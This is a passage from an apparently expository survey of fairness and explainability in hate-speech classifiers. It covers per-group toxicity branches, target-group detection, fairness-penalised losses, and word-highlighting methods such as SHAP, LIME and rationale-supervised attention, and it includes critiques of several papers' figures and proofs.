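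By this calculation, the ordinary model performs better than it first appears to, and the conditional model has a smaller gap than the separate classifiers. The ordinary model's general branch catches slightly more than the conditional one's, 30.2% against 28.8%. The two sets of figures may come from different training runs. The first set is also internally inconsistent. The paper reports that the ordinary model caught 4.2% of toxic comments about men and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless ones. Since harmless comments are far more common, only about 15% of its flags would be correct, but the paper gives 47.7%. The conditional branches beat the ordinary ones in both sets of figures, but the size of the improvement and its effect on the gap are unclear.

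### What a branch's score means

Skipping comments about other groups changes what a branch's score means. The conditional women branch never trains on comments that are only about men, so it isn't trained to give "I hate men" a low score. Its score estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic if the comment is about women, so a high score is not evidence that women are the target.

Ordinary labels train the women branch to give high scores only to comments that are both toxic and about women. A branch that learned this well would come closer to explaining a flag, because its score could identify the group under attack, but in the experiment the ordinary branches learned it badly. The remedy made the scores more accurate for comments about women, but it also removed the reason to treat a high score as a sign that women were the target.

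The data limit both versions. Civil Comments gives each comment one toxicity label and separate labels for the groups it mentions, so "Men are kind and women are idiots" would count as toxic in the branches for both men and women, although it praises men.

To use the conditional branches, a site must first identify which group a comment is about. Gupta and colleagues used human labels for this, even when testing. If a site could do this reliably, the group would at least affect the decision, since changing the detected group from women to men would switch the comment to another branch and could remove the flag. That differs from the model of Vaidya and colleagues, where changing an identity score doesn't change the toxicity score. But a commenter who learns that the women branch produced the score still doesn't know what in the comment made it high.

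### Finding the target group

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora*, trained models to detect which groups a comment targets. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 50,070 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter. Its 11,143 annotators rated comments on ten survey items and said whether each comment was "directed at or about" people on the basis of race, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, age, disability or politics. They could choose several categories, then more specific groups within each.

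The question covers support as well as hostility. "I am a gay person, ask me anything" has a target under this definition, so a correct target label is not a reason to remove a comment.

After excluding labellers who failed quality checks, Sachdeva and colleagues were left with 39,565 comments. Their best model, based on the transformer RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.70 to 0.85 for gender, race, sexual orientation and religion, and did worse on the four rarer categories. For age, its AUC was above 0.90, but the area under its precision-recall curve was below 0.30. The precision-recall measure is more informative because few comments concern age.

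The model had more trouble identifying specific groups than broad categories, with an F1 of about 0.72 for Black people and 0.65 for women. Precision was generally higher than recall, so the model more often missed a group than named a wrong one. A notice based on its predictions would often not name the targeted group, which is probably better than accusing someone of attacking a group they never mentioned.

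The model also worked on some comments from other sources. On HateCheck, a set of artificial test sentences that mostly name their targets, F1 was above 0.92 for every category. On posts from the social network Gab, it ranged from 0.78 for sexual orientation to 0.24 for disability. Some of the Gab errors may reflect different definitions, because the people who labelled the Gab posts recorded a target only when they considered the post hateful.

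The corpus's labels don't distinguish an attack on Black women from a comment that mentions a Black person and a woman separately. Labellers also agreed only moderately on which groups a comment targeted, with scores between 0.6 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement.

A detected target can't help explain why a comment was flagged if the system identifies the target only after flagging the comment. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (Schneider, Shouei et al., 2023) describes a system that first decides whether a post is hateful and then uses a second model to name the target, so the second model's output can't have influenced the flag. That model was correct on 82% of 276 posts from the social network Parler. One of its errors was missing an insult to Muslims that didn't name them.

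Researchers now also ask general-purpose language models which group a text targets. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) uses separate prompts for toxicity and target, so neither answer can affect the other. The models may name only one group, and they label a text "other" if it targets several equally. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a single prompt that contains a target question much like the corpus's and ten survey items, one of them on hate speech. Language models write their answers in sequence, so a target named first could influence the later ratings, but showing that it does would take an intervention test.

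### Making target detection more even

A detector that often overlooks one group would send that group's comments to the wrong branch. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, tried to prevent this by adding a penalty for unequal errors to the training loss:

L = Σ_g E_g + λ Σ_{j<k} (E_j − E_k)².

E_g is the detector's error for group g, the second sum covers every pair of groups, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers set λ to 0.4.

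Suppose a detector's errors for three groups are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 0.9. The squared differences are 0, 0.09 and 0.09, so the penalty is 0.4 × 0.18, or about 0.07, and the loss is about 0.97. A second detector with an error of 0.32 for every group would have a higher total error, 0.96, but no penalty. Its loss would therefore be lower, although it is worse for two of the groups.

The researchers say that comparing pairs reveals differences that a comparison with the average can hide. With squared differences, however, the two penalties differ only by a constant factor, because the sum over pairs always equals the number of groups times the sum of squared distances from the average. In the example, the average is 0.3, the squared distances are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, and three times their sum is again 0.18.

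To evaluate the detector, they used balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the detector recognises that a comment is about a group, and how often it recognises that a comment isn't. These are the results for seven racial groups in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus:

| Group | Ordinary loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80.3% | 83.2% |
| Black | 86.9% | 83.9% |
| Latinx | 81.1% | 83.5% |
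| Middle Eastern | 84.9% | 83.4% |
| Native American | 65.0% | 79.0% |
| Pacific Islander | 67.9% | 78.3% |
| White | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| Gap between best and worst | 21.9 points | 5.5 points |

The gap narrowed mostly because results improved for the groups where they had been worst. An alternative loss designed to equalise only the false negative rates left a gap of 11.4 points.

On the HateXplain dataset, with five racial groups, the gap in balanced accuracy between the best and worst groups fell from 10.96 to 5.19 points. About three quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for the best group, Asian people, for whom balanced accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.5%. For Hispanic people, the worst group, it rose only from 70.8% to 72.3%. The average across groups barely changed.

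The scores on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus may be too high. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease describe it as having 135,556 posts, nearly three times the number of comments that Sachdeva and colleagues report. They also give 57,687 posts for HateXplain, which Schneider and colleagues describe as about 20,000 posts with three labels each. Gupta and colleagues probably counted each labeller's answer as a separate post. HateXplain comes with a fixed split into training and test data, but they split the Measuring Hate Speech corpus at random, so the same comment could have ended up in both. This would probably have raised the scores for every loss function they compared, so it casts less doubt on the reduced gap than on the scores themselves.

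Many comments in the corpus target six or seven groups at once, often through a phrase such as "non-white". A detector could therefore improve for the two smallest groups, Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, by learning to recognise such phrases, without getting better at judging comments specifically about either group.

The researchers argue that systems that judge toxicity by group must first find the target, but they didn't test toxicity detection, so they don't show that detecting targets more evenly across groups leads to more even flagging. Errors in the two steps can add up. If a detector missed a fifth of the comments about women and nothing else caught them, the women branch's recall of 31.2% would fall to about 25%.

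### Do equal error rates rule out equal accuracy?

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease chose equal accuracy over a more common standard, equalized odds. Equalized odds requires a detector to have the same true positive rate (TPR, or recall) and the same false positive rate (FPR) for every group. They present a theorem that a detector can meet both standards only if all groups have the same base rate (the share of comments about them) or the detector guesses at random.

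The first half of this is easy to derive. Let p be a group's base rate and TNR the true negative rate, which is 1 − FPR. The detector's accuracy for the group is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR = TNR + p × (TPR − TNR).

If groups A and B have the same TPR and TNR, subtracting one accuracy from the other leaves

accuracy gap = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − TNR).

The gap disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if TPR equals TNR, whatever the base rates are.

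The proof in the paper's appendix reaches the second case as TPR + FPR = 1, but wrongly describes it as random guessing. A detector guesses at random if it names a group equally often whether or not the comment is about it, so that TPR equals FPR. A coin toss fits both descriptions, with every rate at 0.5. But a detector that recognises 90% of the comments about each group, and 90% of those not about it, also has TPR + FPR = 1, and it is far from random, with 90% accuracy for every group. A perfect detector meets both standards too, as Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) had already pointed out in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, which proposed a training method that aims for both at once. The 2026 paper cites this work as its source for equal accuracy.

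A second theorem makes a similar claim about another measure of unequal error rates. Its proof fails at the last step, where the error rates drop out of the equation, leaving the product of the two groups' total numbers of comments on both sides. The equation therefore holds for any base rates and doesn't imply that they must match.

The paper's example comes close to refuting the theorem. Of 200 posts, 100 are about group A and 20 about group B. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30 for both groups, accuracy is 75% for A and 71% for B. The formula gives the same gap of 0.04 (0.4 × 0.1). In the researchers' preferred alternative, accuracy is 77% for both groups. The FPR is then 0.23 for both, and the TPR is 0.77 for A and 0.75 for B. The error rates differ only because 77% of 20 posts is 15.4, and the detector can't recognise a fraction of a post.

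The weaker claim that equal error rates usually produce unequal accuracy is still true, because real detectors seldom have exactly equal TPR and TNR. But which groups have lower accuracy depends on which of the two rates is higher. The researchers argue that equalized odds harms rarely targeted groups, and this is true in their example because TPR is higher than TNR. With the ordinary loss, however, their actual detector recognised on average 58% of the comments about a group, yet only 7.65% of all its decisions were wrong, so its TNR must have been much higher than its TPR. For such a detector, equal error rates would mean lower accuracy for the groups that people write about most.

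The conflict doesn't affect the experiments, because the theorem concerns plain accuracy and the experiments measured balanced accuracy, (TPR + TNR)/2. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on base rates, so groups with equal error rates also have equal balanced accuracy.

Equal balanced accuracy doesn't mean equal error rates. A detector with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 for one group, and the opposite for another, has a balanced accuracy of 0.8 for both. It would often name the first group wrongly and often miss the second. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease consider these errors equally undesirable, but they are quite different for someone who receives a notice about a removed comment. The first error would falsely accuse them of targeting a group, while the second would leave a targeted group out of the notice.

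### Reducing gaps without showing a target

A classifier can become more equally accurate across groups without showing which group a comment is about. *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found large gaps in a BERT classifier's accuracy. On one dataset, it was 86% accurate for comments about South Asian people but only 43% for gay men and 41% for Black women. There was little training data for those two groups, but that can't fully explain the gap, because there was only slightly more for South Asian people. The researchers suggest that differences in style may also contribute, since the words people use against some groups rarely appear in the rest of the data.

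The method gives every word a "hate sense" by comparing the word in context with the names of the dataset's hate speech categories and picking the closest. It adds that category's representation to the word's own, and a final classifier combines the results. Training rewards the model when the most common hateful sense matches the comment's label, and penalises it for finding many different senses in one comment. The method aims to treat "gay" differently in a hostile sentence and a harmless one.

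| Accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 41% | 59% |
| Gay men | 43% | 57% |
| Women | 73% | 71% |
| Hispanic people | 60% | 56% |
| Gap between best and worst group | 45 points | 29 points |
| All test comments | 78% | 77% |

The paper says that the "variance" between groups fell from 0.14 to 0.10, although these figures match the standard deviation. On HateXplain it fell from 0.09 to 0.06, again with a one-point loss in overall accuracy. Results for individual groups may be unreliable because the researchers included any group with at least 25 test comments. In a group of 25, a single comment changes accuracy by four points.

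*Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents GetFair, a system that uses the target group but is designed to keep it from affecting the score. GetFair receives a comment with human labels for its targets. A small network uses each target's name to generate a filter that alters the comment's internal representation. Adversarial training adjusts the filters so that a second network can't identify the target from the filtered representation, which GetFair uses to compute the hate speech score. Because each filter depends only on the group's name, the system can produce one for a group that was absent from its training data.

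In one experiment with Jigsaw's data, Chen and colleagues trained GetFair without any comments about Muslims or white people, then tested it on comments about those groups. Half the test comments were hateful. GetFair was 73.7% accurate, compared with 59.5% for the method of Shah and colleagues. When the groups left out of training were women and Black people, GetFair was 77.8% accurate and the other method 65.9%.

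Their main measure of fairness is less convincing because it can hide a large difference in one type of error. They calculated the average distance between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, did the same for false negatives, and combined the two averages with the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller number. In the test with women and Black people, the average distance was 0.1 points for false positives and 5.7 for false negatives, so the system was much more likely to miss attacks on one group than on the other. Yet the combined value was 0.2 points, which looks better than the 0.4 points in the test with Muslims and white people, where neither distance exceeded 0.9.

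A useless classifier can also have small gaps. In one test on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, another method had a better combined value than GetFair but was only 50.5% accurate, about the same as a coin toss.

GetFair outputs a single score. A site could show the target labels next to it, but GetFair's training is meant to make the score independent of them, so the better the method works, the less the labels explain. The conditional branches of Gupta, Lee and colleagues instead use the group as information. Each approach suits a different kind of error. Removing information about the group should help when a classifier flags harmless comments because they contain a word like "gay", but it may do harm when the meaning of a phrase depends on the target. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease give the example of "wet back", which can be a plain description or a slur against Latinx people. Chen and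 colleagues cite the conditional method but didn't include it among the five methods they compared with GetFair, so the two approaches still haven't been compared directly on the same comments.

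## Highlighting the words behind a flag

A highlight marks the words in a comment that raised its score. It could show a commenter whether "gay" or "idiots" led to a flag. Target labels and separate scores for each group don't show this. But different methods can highlight different words in the same comment.

### How highlights are made

The simplest method deletes each word in turn and records how far the score falls. It works poorly when either of two words would be enough to trigger a flag, as in "Gay and queer people are welcome". Deleting "gay" lowers the toy classifier's score by only 0.20 and deleting "queer" by 0.17, but deleting both lowers it by 0.77.

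Shapley values, a technique from game theory, divide this joint effect between the words. The method adds the words one at a time and averages each word's contribution over every possible order. If "gay" comes first, it raises the score from 0.21 to 0.81, a contribution of 0.60. If it comes after "queer", it adds only 0.20. Its average contribution is therefore 0.40. The average for "queer" is 0.37, and the two add up to 0.77. Twenty words can be added in more than two quintillion orders, so programs such as SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) estimate the averages.

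LIME makes many copies of the comment, masks random words in each, and has the classifier score them. It then fits a simple linear model to those scores and highlights the words with the largest weights.

Gradient methods, which need access to the network's internals, calculate how quickly the score would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Gradient × Input multiplies this rate by those numbers. It can underrate important words when the score is close to 1, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. In the toy example, it gives "gay" only 0.05. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from an empty input to the full comment, and gives "gay" 0.40 and "queer" 0.37. These match the Shapley values here, but the two methods can give different values on a real network.

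A transformer computes attention weights as it classifies a comment, so they require no extra calculation. BERT places a marker at the start of each comment and classifies the comment from the marker's final representation. Developers can highlight the words with the highest attention weights for that marker. These weights show how one part of the network combined information, which may not match each word's effect on the score. BERT also has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, so developers have to choose which set to show.

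The choice of method matters less when summarizing many comments than when explaining one. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to each list the 400 words that contributed most to a classifier's toxicity scores. The two lists shared 307 words, and Integrated Gradients took about 0.2 seconds per comment, compared with 30 for SHAP. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared how four methods ranked the words within each post. The highest rank correlation between any two methods was about 0.45, and LIME's correlations with the others were near zero or negative.

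### Calculating the score from the highlights

Developers can also build a classifier that scores words or phrases first and calculates the comment's score from them. Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021), in *ToxCCIn*, assume that a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic part. Their model gives every word i a toxicity score, sᵢ, and uses the highest as the score for the post:

score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

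Training gives equal weight to two errors, one on the post's label and one on the words that people marked as toxic. On a selection of Civil Comments that included thousands of harmless comments with words such as "stupid", the model had an average F1 of 0.89 across toxic and harmless comments. Ordinary BERT reached 0.81 and a logistic regression similar to the toy classifier 0.83.

A human study then compared the new model's highlights with those of the logistic regression. Annotators saw the three highest-scoring words from each model for 637 toxic or offensive posts, without knowing which model had chosen them. Two annotators agreed on 78% of the posts. Among those, they preferred the new model's words for 53.7% and the logistic regression's for 24.0%, and had no preference for the rest. This shows that the new model's words were more convincing, but not that they helped anyone understand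 a decision. Logistic regression adds up its word weights to get the score, so its highlights accurately showed how it calculated the score, even though annotators preferred them less often.

Even when a post's score is the score of its highlighted word, another word may be the reason that score is high. Xiang and colleagues report that their model flagged the harmless sentence "I have never seen a suspect identified as a 'brown' man" and gave "brown" the highest score, 0.527. When they replaced "suspect" with "mom", the score of "brown" fell to 0.141, and with "scammer" it rose to 0.972. Highlighting only "brown" would not show that its score depended on this other word.

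*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) scores whole phrases to find out what moderators of Reddit communities remove in practice. Its model, the Partial Attention Transformer, learns from comments that moderators removed or kept. During training, the model cuts a random phrase out of each comment, scores the phrase and the remainder separately, and adds the two scores to predict the moderators' decision. It can then score any phrase alone.

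The team trained a separate model for each of 97 communities. When the models used both parts of a comment, their average AUC was 0.89, almost the same as BERT's 0.90. When they averaged the scores of three-word phrases, their AUC was 0.83, so short phrases contain much of the information needed to predict removals. GPT-4o reached only 0.72 when the researchers told it the community's name, and 0.63 when they also gave it the official rules.

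The phrase scores reveal differences that a site's written rules may not show. "Asian man" scored 0.96 in a community about video games but 0.49 in one about politics. With help from chatbots, the researchers also wrote 50 neutral comments containing "mod", short for moderator. Sixteen of the 60 classifiers they tested flagged all 50.

In 16% of communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that mentioned "mod". But the researchers had balanced the dataset so that half of its comments were removed ones, while on Reddit only about 5% are. A 90% removal rate in the dataset would correspond to about 32% on the site. The classifiers may therefore overestimate how often moderators remove comments containing the word.

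### Measuring plausibility and faithfulness

To measure plausibility, researchers usually compare a highlight with a rationale, the words that people marked as the reason for their label. Precision, P, is the share of highlighted words that people also marked. Recall, R, is the share of the marked words that the method highlighted. Token F1 combines the two:

token F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A stricter measure, IOU F1, divides the number of words in both selections by the number in either, and counts a match only if the result is above 0.5. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the method ranks marked words above unmarked ones and doesn't require a fixed highlight length.

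Two other measures test faithfulness by changing the comment. Let m(x) be the classifier's probability for its predicted label on comment x, and let r be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that mattered should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should produce nearly the same probability. Negative sufficiency means the classifier assigns a higher probability without the rest of the comment.

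Suppose a labeller marks "are idiots" in "Gay people are idiots", which the toy classifier scores 0.86. Three possible highlights give these results:

| Highlight | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiots" | 0.67 | 0.86 − 0.81 = 0.05 | 0.86 − 0.28 = 0.58 |
| "Gay" | 0 | 0.86 − 0.28 = 0.58 | 0.86 − 0.81 = 0.05 |
| "Gay" and "idiots" | 0.50 | 0.86 − 0.21 = 0.65 | 0.86 − 0.86 = 0 |

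The highlight "idiots" is the most plausible but the least faithful. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its token F1 is 0.67. It doesn't count as a match under IOU F1, because its overlap is exactly 0.5 and a match requires more than that.

### HateXplain

*HateXplain* provides the best-known collection of human rationales for hate speech. The researchers used lists of abusive words to find 20,148 English posts on Twitter and Gab. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and chose the community it concerned. If most labellers called a post hateful or offensive, two or three people then marked the words that justified the label. They marked between five and six words per post on average.

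The posts include 5,935 labelled hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal. The researchers excluded another 919 because the three workers each chose a different label. Agreement on the labels was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Normal posts have no rationales, so if a classifier wrongly flags "I am a gay person, ask me anything", there are no marked words to compare with its highlight. Plausibility scores therefore cover correct flags and leave out wrongful ones, which people have most reason to appeal.

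The baseline models learn from the class labels, and some also learn from the rationales. The researchers averaged the workers' marks for each post and converted them into target attention weights that add up to 1. For normal posts, every word gets the same weight. Training then reduces

L = L_class + λ L_attention,

where L_class is the error in the predicted class and L_attention is the error in the attention weights. The researchers chose λ = 100 because it gave the best classification, so they might have obtained better highlights with another value.

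The researchers use the community labels only to measure bias, not to train these models. They calculate AUCs for each of ten communities and summarise them with the generalized mean. Hate speech and offensive posts both count as toxic. The table compares BERT and a recurrent network, each with and without rationale training. The last three rows give results for highlights based on attention.

| Measure | BERT, class only | BERT, class and rationale | Recurrent, class only | Recurrent, class and rationale |
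|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.653 | 0.691 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.662 | 0.636 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.668 | 0.674 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.411 | 0.369 | 0.506 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.278 | 0.281 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | 0.160 | 0.001 | 0.039 |

Rationale training reduced BERT's bias on all three measures but made its attention highlights less plausible and less faithful. It made the recurrent network's highlights much more plausible but lowered its BPSN AUC, so the model became more likely to rate harmless posts about a community as more toxic than toxic posts on other subjects. The drop in BPSN AUC contradicts the researchers' summary that rationale training reduced bias on every measure.

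The later *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) lists the recurrent network's BPSN AUC as 0.691 instead of 0.636, which would remove the contradiction. But 0.691 is also the network's Subgroup AUC, so the later figure may be a copying error. BERT's results show the separation between bias and plausibility whichever figure is correct.

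The bias measures depend only on how the model ranks posts by their scores, so a developer can reduce measured bias without making the highlighted words match the ones people marked. A closer match also doesn't ensure that harmless posts about a group score below toxic ones.

How faithful the highlights are also depends on the method used to produce them. With LIME, rationale training raised BERT's comprehensiveness from 0.436 to 0.500, while token F1 fell slightly, from 0.468 to 0.452. With another method, the same model's highlights were less faithful.

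### Newer ways to learn from rationales

Two later methods improve on these results. *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (Kim, Lee and Sohn, 2022) introduced masked rationale prediction, which trains BERT in two stages. In the first, BERT receives a post and a record of which words people marked, with parts of the record hidden. It learns to predict the hidden parts from the words and the rest of the record. In the second, it learns to classify posts from the words alone.

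Eilertsen and colleagues instead train one of BERT's 144 sets of attention weights to match the human marks, while the model learns to classify posts. For each post labelled hateful or offensive, they add the average squared difference between attention and the marks:

L = L_class + α × average of (aᵢ − rᵢ)².

Here aᵢ is the attention to word i, and rᵢ is 1 if at least half of the people who supplied rationales marked that word and 0 otherwise. The attention values add up to 1, so this error can't reach zero when people marked several words. It is smallest when the model divides its attention equally among those words. The researchers set α to 10 and averaged the results of five training runs.

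| Model | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Token F1 | IOU F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, class only | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.447 |
| BERT with original rationale training | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.411 | 0.120 | 0.424 |
| Masked rationale prediction | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 | 0.504 | 0.141 | 0.479 |
| Supervised attention | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 | 0.651 | 0.539 | 0.417 |

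Masked rationale prediction did better than the original rationale training on every measure in the table, so a method can reduce bias and improve highlights at the same time. The bias measure that improved most was BNSP AUC, which falls when a model misses attacks on particular groups. However, the highlights were barely better than those of ordinary BERT, and their AUPRC was lower than BERT's (0.745 versus 0.778).

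Kim, Lee and Sohn also trained a control that guessed hidden words instead of hidden marks. Its BPSN AUC was only 0.677, which suggests the benefit came from the rationales, not just the extra training stage. A version with all the marks hidden had a BPSN AUC of 0.746, almost as high as the main model's, so seeing some of the marks adds little.

Supervised attention produced far more plausible highlights, but was worse than masked rationale prediction on all three bias measures. Its Subgroup AUC was lower than that of ordinary BERT. These results are hard to reconcile with Eilertsen and colleagues' conclusion that their method improves interpretability and faithfulness without compromising fairness. The method's comprehensiveness is also lower than ordinary BERT's, although its sufficiency is better, at −0.013 compared with 0.057. One possible explanation is that the chosen set of attention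 weights was trained to match the human marks while the other 143 sets supplied much of the information for the classification.

### When people mark different words

Token F1 treats the marked words as the correct answer, but people often disagree about which words justify a label. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average overlap of 0.35 between different people's marks on the same English posts. The overlap was 0.67 on a Portuguese dataset where two experts marked Instagram comments about politicians.

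One English post attacked supporters of immigration and Muslim refugees. Two of the three labellers called it hate speech and marked words such as "immigration" and "islamic". The third called it merely offensive and also marked "refugees" and "idiot". A majority vote keeps only the words that most labellers marked.

Muscato and colleagues compared this with "soft" rationales, which record how many people marked each word. The best soft version of supervised attention raised token F1 from 0.651 to 0.681 and AUPRC from 0.753 to 0.798. That token F1 is higher than any in the original *HateXplain* results, but the recurrent network with rationale training has a higher AUPRC, 0.841. Muscato and colleagues didn't measure bias between groups, so masked rationale prediction still has the best bias results among the methods compared here.

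The same study's results are a reason to distrust small differences in plausibility. A version of supervised attention trained on randomly sampled words had the highest IOU F1 in English, 0.557, compared with 0.539 for the version trained on majority marks. It's unclear from the main text whether the sample came from the whole post or only from words that someone had marked, which would make the result less surprising. On the Portuguese comments, where people agreed more, random sampling did much worse, with an IOU F1 of 0.373 compared with 0.716.

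### Other languages and other rationales

Qureshi and colleagues trained classifiers on the English posts and on about 6,500 posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common on Indian social media. They added a training penalty for differences between the model's explanation and human rationales, and tried four explanation methods. The table shows results for each model's highest-ranked words. Tests used from three to 25 of these words, and always fewer than ten for LIME. Prediction drop is the fall in the model's confidence after the researchers removed those words.

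| Explanation method | English: token F1 | English: prediction drop | Hinglish: token F1 | Hinglish: prediction drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Attention was the most plausible method in English but among the least plausible in Hinglish, so developers can't assume that a method chosen for one language will work in another. Classification improved by at most two F1 points in either language. The researchers conclude that training with gradients or attention made explanations more plausible and faithful, but this improvement can't be measured from their results table because it gives no explanation scores for the models without rationale training.

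*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) applies supervised attention to words that experts linked to moral categories such as harm, fairness and loyalty. This could make highlights more informative by pairing each marked passage with a type of moral concern.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), the most recent study here, reverses the usual approach by training for fairness and then checking the highlights. RoBERTa with fairness-aware training had an average AUPRC of 0.59 with Integrated Gradients, compared with 0.52 for BERT. Its IOU F1 was 0.34, compared with 0.26 for BERT. But ordinary RoBERTa also did better than BERT, so fairness training can't account for the whole difference.

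### Finding and reducing reliance on group words

Developers can use highlights to find faults even if they never show them to commenters. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on another 4,000. It wrongly flagged 118 harmless comments and missed 120 toxic ones. There were far fewer toxic comments, so it missed 38% of them but flagged only 3.2% of the harmless ones. The researchers nevertheless interpret the similar totals as a sign that the model is not biased towards either error.

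In selected examples, SHAP often traced a mistaken flag to a single word, such as a swear word or political term. When the model missed indirect abuse, many words each contributed a little to its decision. The researchers didn't count how often either pattern occurred, so the examples only suggest what to investigate.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, went further and used explanations to change a classifier. They collected 25 words, including "muslim" and "black", that contributed strongly to hate speech scores. To measure a word's importance, their method masks the word and records the change in the model's output before its conversion into a probability. It repeats this with different nearby words, sampled from a language model, and averages the changes:

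φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)].

Training then penalises the importance of every listed word in a post:

L = L_class + α Σ φ(w)².

In the toy classifier, the importance of "gay" is always its weight, 2.8. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.8², or about 0.78, and training can reduce it only by lowering the weight. BERT can instead learn to give the word less importance on average while still using the word when the surrounding words make the sentence hateful.

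The researchers trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab and compared the penalty with deleting the listed words. They also tested the models on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained those words, assuming that none of the articles were hate speech. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | News articles correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
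| Ordinary BERT | 67.9% | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| Group words deleted | 63.4% | 60.1% | 89.8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5% | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 90.1% |

Deleting group words cut wrongful flags on news articles but made the classifier miss more hate speech. The stronger penalty cut wrongful flags just as much without making it miss more. The benefit was smaller on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, partly because ordinary BERT already left 92.3% of the news articles unflagged. The stronger penalty raised this to 95.4%.

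The news test matters because the penalty directly reduces measured importance, so a lower value isn't independent evidence that the bias has gone. In the word rankings, "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places and "poisoned" rose by 357, which makes sense, but "stayed" rose by 5,606, which is less reassuring. The classifier may have replaced some old accidental associations with new ones.

Greco and colleagues instead change the training data. Their system, NLPGuard, uses Integrated Gradients to list a classifier's most influential words. GPT-3.5 then identifies those that refer to characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The system changes the training comments that contain those words, and developers retrain the classifier.

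The NLPGuard study examined a version of Detoxify trained on Wikipedia comments. Of the 400 words that contributed most to toxicity scores, GPT-3.5 labeled 93 as references to protected characteristics, while one expert annotator identified 72 and another 66. An existing word list contained just nine, so an audit that searches only for familiar group terms can miss many such references.

Deleting every training sentence that contained one of the 93 words reduced the count to 37 after retraining, but 21 of those weren't among the original 93, so the classifier had come to rely more on other group words. Deleting only the words reduced the count to 40 and raised F1 from 0.815 to 0.828. The researchers found fewer false positives overall but didn't compare error rates between groups, so the reduced reliance on group words doesn't show that the classifier treats groups more equally.

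Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested the link between highlights and bias more directly. They replaced words for one group in comments with words for other groups and recorded how much each prediction changed. They then checked whether explanations had given the group word more importance in the predictions that changed more. Several of the 16 variants of explanation methods were generally good at identifying these predictions. Deleting words worked best for BERT, and gradient methods that ignore whether a word raises or lowers the score worked best for the language model Qwen3-4B.

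The methods with the best faithfulness scores weren't necessarily the best at finding bias. A method can therefore help an auditor even if it wouldn't give a commenter an accurate explanation. Explanations that language models wrote themselves were less reliable for finding biased predictions than methods that measured the influence of each word.

The researchers found that highlights could help reduce bias during training but were less useful for choosing the fairest of several classifiers, partly because reducing one kind of bias can increase another. After the team added copies of training comments with the group words swapped, switching a comment's references between Black and white people changed BERT's predictions by an average of 0.5 points, down from 3.2. But the gap in false negative rates between comments about the two groups grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points. A developer who looked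 only at the importance of group words could choose the retrained classifier without noticing that it protected one group much less well than the other.

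## Explanations that name the target, the attack and the rule

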